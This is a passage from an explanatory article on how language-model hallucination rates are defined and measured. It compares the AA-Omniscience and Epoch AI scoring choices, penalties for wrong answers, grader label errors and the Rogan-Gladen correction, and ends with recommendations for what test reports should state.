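| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 60.8% | 36.1% | Claude |
| Wrong answers, out of attempted questions | 61.4% | 55.5% | Claude |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 98.4% | 50.8% | Claude |

The two models would tie if each error subtracted about 0.38 points. Claude was the better choice for anyone who thinks a false answer does more harm than that, relative to the good a correct one does.

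A researcher could reasonably call any of the last three rows a hallucination rate. GPT-4o's rate would be about 61% by two of them and 98% by the third, so a rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

### AA-Omniscience

Many of the hallucination rates published in 2026 use the last denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* for a test run by their company, Artificial Analysis, which compares language models. The original test had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system that used GPT-5 wrote the questions from published sources. Models can't search the web, and they are told in the prompt to give only the answer, or to make clear that they don't know it, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer.

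A model grader assigns one of four grades. The partial grade is for an accurate answer at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the gold answer is 24.8. Two scores then take the errors into account:

$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+i+p+n} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i+p+n}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts one point for each error. The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers and measures the share of the remaining responses that were wrong.

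A model that declined every question would get a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0. That index would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. Every model in the paper attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a model that declined every question would still score 0.

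The grading prompt is also lenient toward some guesses. One of its examples is a response about who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. The response states that the model is not aware of the answer, "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The prompt labels this response "not attempted", so it doesn't raise the hallucination rate.

On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by four points, so the lower hallucination rate did not come at the expense of correct answers. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the lowest rate on the new version as 4%, shared by Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. These rates can't be compared directly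 with GPT-6 Astra's 51%, because the remaining questions are harder.

### What that rate leaves out

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the new version, 79%, and the highest index, 67, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score. By the formula above, it must have given wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. These are part of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 57%, give or take six points for rounding. Because that rate is a share of only those 21%, it doesn't mean that most of what the model stated was false.

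The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not get right. In the 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so they answered about 39% and 49% of the questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower accuracy of 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered only about 22% of the questions wrongly.

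The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. It then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline. It still gives the same 30 wrong answers, but its rate is now 30 out of 40, or 75%, while its index rises from 10 to 30.

Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because it includes only those the model failed. Claude Fable 5.2 failed a hard fifth of the test. A weak model may fail nearly all of it, including questions that are obviously beyond it and therefore easy to decline. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the new version, 8%, probably mostly because it declined to answer. Declining is useful, particularly if the model can look things up, but a user who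 wants answers would also need to see its accuracy.

Because models are prompted to give only the answer, the test also can't measure how many false side claims they would make in an ordinary conversation.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai, Nachum and Zhang of OpenAI, with Vempala of Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep hallucinating partly because of how researchers score them. Most leading tests report accuracy, so a model does better by guessing than by admitting ignorance. If it guesses strangers' birthdays, for example, it will be right about once in 365 tries, while a model that always admits ignorance will never be marked right. Developers who pick the version of a model with the best test results will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and his colleagues think that adding another hallucination test won't change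 this while the main tests still reward guessing, so the scoring of those tests has to change.

They propose stating the penalty in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, because a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses three points. For a confidence threshold $t$, the matching penalty is $t/(1-t)$, which comes from rearranging the earlier rule for when a guess raises the expected score.

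The AA-Omniscience prompt says that a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but not how much worse. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering raises its expected index, but declining lowers its expected hallucination rate. Part of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from what each developer assumed about the penalty for an error. Stating the penalty in the prompt would remove the need for such assumptions.

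A penalty for wrong answers would help only if models can judge how likely they are to be right. In 2024, Wei and colleagues asked models to give a confidence with each answer. All of them overstated it, though the larger models did so less. With a three-point penalty, a model that is 80% sure but right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.6 points per answer. Models did have some useful information about their own reliability. When they were asked the same question 100 times, the answers they gave more often were more likely to be right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy.

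OpenAI also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure. But no model can be perfectly accurate, because some questions are impossible to answer.

### Telling the model to guess

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, instead encourages models to guess when it runs SimpleQA Verified. Since August 27, 2026, it has added to every question an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Epoch also tells the model that a wrong answer carries no penalty and asks for a single best guess. It chose the wording after testing nine versions, and the question alone, on 12 models.

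There was good reason to add the new instruction, because accuracy scores had depended on how willing the models were to answer as well as on what they knew. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. With the new instruction, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1% across the models that Epoch retested.

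Epoch wants to measure what models can recall, and it reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score that Google uses for the same test. Its results can't serve as hallucination rates. Nearly every response is an answer, so nearly every failure is a wrong answer, and the AA-Omniscience formula would give almost every model a rate close to 100%. A wrong guess is also hardly a false statement presented as fact when the model has just been told to guess.

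A published rate therefore depends on the tested model's prompt as well as the grader's. Claude Haiku 4.5 would look very cautious on the bare questions and reckless with Epoch's prompt, although its knowledge is the same in both cases.

### How label errors spread

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Labeling errors can change the result by more than the difference between two good models, particularly when a test runs one imperfect program after another.

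Suppose a model responds to 100 questions, abstaining on 40, answering 30 correctly and 30 wrongly. Its true hallucination rate is 30%. Suppose also that the test first removes abstentions using a list of refusal phrases, which catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the answers. Such lists tend to flag answers that contain an apology or a stray "do not know". The test then uses name matching to mark every remaining response that lacks the gold answer as wrong.

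| | Abstentions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Flagged by the phrase list | 28 | 3 | 3 | 34 |
| Left for name matching | 12 | 27 | 27 | 66 |
| Reported as hallucinations | 12 | 0 | 27 | 39 |

The test counts 39 hallucinations instead of 30, even though name matching made no mistakes about the actual answers. Twelve of the 39 are honest statements that the model doesn't know, worded in ways the list does not include. The test also misses three real hallucinations because they contain a listed phrase.

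In practice, name matching would add more errors, because it also rejects some right answers. In the EVOUNA data, it failed 10% to 24% of the answers that people accepted. At those rates, it would reject three to six of the 27 right answers here, and the reported figure would be between 42 and 45.

The errors also shrink the measured difference between models. Suppose a more cautious model abstains on 80 questions and gets 10 right and 10 wrong. The same list misses 24 of its abstentions and excludes one of its wrong answers, so the test reports 24 + 9 = 33 hallucinations. The second model hallucinates a third as often as the first, but its published rate would be 33%, compared with 39% for the first.

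A larger test would reduce the effect of chance, but the list would still miss 30% of the abstentions. Repeating the test would not reveal this problem either. Jackson and colleagues ran several models ten times on AA-Omniscience and found that the index hardly changed, which suggests that chance variation is small, but a grader that made the same mistakes every time would produce equally stable scores.

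### Correcting for a known error rate

If researchers know how often a scorer makes each kind of error, they can estimate the true hallucination rate from the reported one. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, using the standard correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

It needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the scorer catches, here 0.7 of the abstentions. Specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone, here 0.9 of the answers. If the true rate is $\theta$, the observed rate is

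$$\text{observed} = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The phrase list flagged 34% of the first model's responses. The corrected rate is (0.34 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.6, or 40%, which is the true share of abstentions. For the cautious model, the list flagged 58%, and the correction gives 80%, which is also the true share.

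The formula can correct the hallucination rate in the same way, but one model's error rates no longer apply to another. For the first model, the whole procedure caught 27 of 30 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 12 of the 70 acceptable responses. Using those error rates, the formula corrects the first model's measured hallucination rate from 39% to 30%. It corrects the cautious model's from 33% to about 22%, but the true rate is 10%. The procedure's false alarms all come from abstentions, and the cautious model abstains far more often. Researchers would have to measure the error rates separately for each model, or for abstentions, right answers and wrong answers.

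The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the sample that people checked. If they had found the 70% by reading just 40 abstentions, the list's real sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%, and the corrected abstention rate anywhere from 53% down to 33%.

Correcting a refusal rate with error rates from a sample that differs from the full test can give an impossible result. In the sample that Campbell and colleagues checked by hand, their refusal patterns had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 73%. The patterns flagged 12.2% of responses in the full set. Correcting that figure with the sample's sensitivity and specificity gives a refusal rate of about −22%, so the sample's error rates can't apply to the full set.

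### Detectors that learned to count words

Bad labels can also mislead researchers about which methods work. Many studies, for example, tested hallucination detectors against labels from ROUGE, which measures word overlap.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) re-scored several established detectors in *The Illusion of Progress*. Their human studies showed that ROUGE labels flagged most real hallucinations but also many acceptable responses. When they used a model grader's labels, which agreed better with human judgments, the performance of some detectors fell by as much as 45.9%. Simple rules based only on response length did about as well as some complicated methods.

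Two of the *Frankenstein* responses suggest why length works so well as a detector. With a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.3, which several studies used, response H counts as a hallucination. It names Mary Shelley, but the name is only two of its 13 words, so it scores 0.27. Response D, "Percy Shelley", scores 0.50 and passes. A detector that flagged the longer response would match both labels, even though H is correct and D is wrong.

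### The eight responses under each formula

The other *Frankenstein* responses show how different errors can produce similar totals. Under SimpleQA's rules, A, B, C and H are correct, D and F are incorrect, and E and G are not attempted. The accuracy is 50%, the F-score is 57% and the index is 25. The hallucination rate depends on the definition:

| What counts as a hallucination | Responses that count | Rate |
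|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, out of all eight | D, F | 25% |
| Incorrect, out of the six attempted | D, F | 33% |
| Any false claim about the novel | C, D, F | 37.5% |
| Incorrect, out of the four not correct | D, F | 50% |
| The text "Mary Shelley" is missing | B, D, E, G | 50% |
| Anything but the exact gold answer | B, C, D, E, F, G, H | 87.5% |

Name containment and the no-false-claim criterion give fairly close rates, 50% and 37.5%, but only response D fails both. Cohen's kappa for the two sets of labels is −0.25, which means the labels agree less often than expected by chance.

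Two of the 50% figures in the table also come from different responses. One counts a true denial, an honest-sounding refusal and the author's birth name as hallucinations. The other counts two false answers and divides by four. If two published tests each reported 50%, a reader could not detect such a difference from the figures alone.

### What a test report should state

A test report should, above all, give the four counts, $c$, $i$, $p$ and $n$, for each model, so that readers who dislike the chosen formula can calculate a rate with a different one. It should also give the formula, including the denominator, for any rate it calls a hallucination rate.

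To interpret the counts, readers need to know the scoring criterion, including whether a response must give the right name and whether a false side claim makes it fail. They also need the rules for scoring denials and abstentions, with an example of each difficult case: a true denial that doesn't answer the question, a false claim that no record exists, a list of guesses, and a wrong name after "I'm not sure". The report should also include the prompt given to the tested model, since it may encourage or forbid guessing.

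The report should include the code and the lists of names and phrases if a matching program did the scoring, or the exact model version and full prompt if a model did. Jackson and colleagues do most of this for AA-Omniscience. They name the grader and print both prompts. They say they chose that grader because it agreed with human grading better than three other models did, but they do not report how well it agreed.

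That missing figure should come from a sample that people labeled under the same criterion, without seeing the scorer's labels. The report should explain how the researchers chose the sample, and give false alarms and misses separately for each model instead of one agreement percentage. The sample should include long responses, denials and hedged answers, because a scorer that labels short answers like "Mary Shelley" and "I don't know" perfectly may still fail on most of what a chatbot writes.
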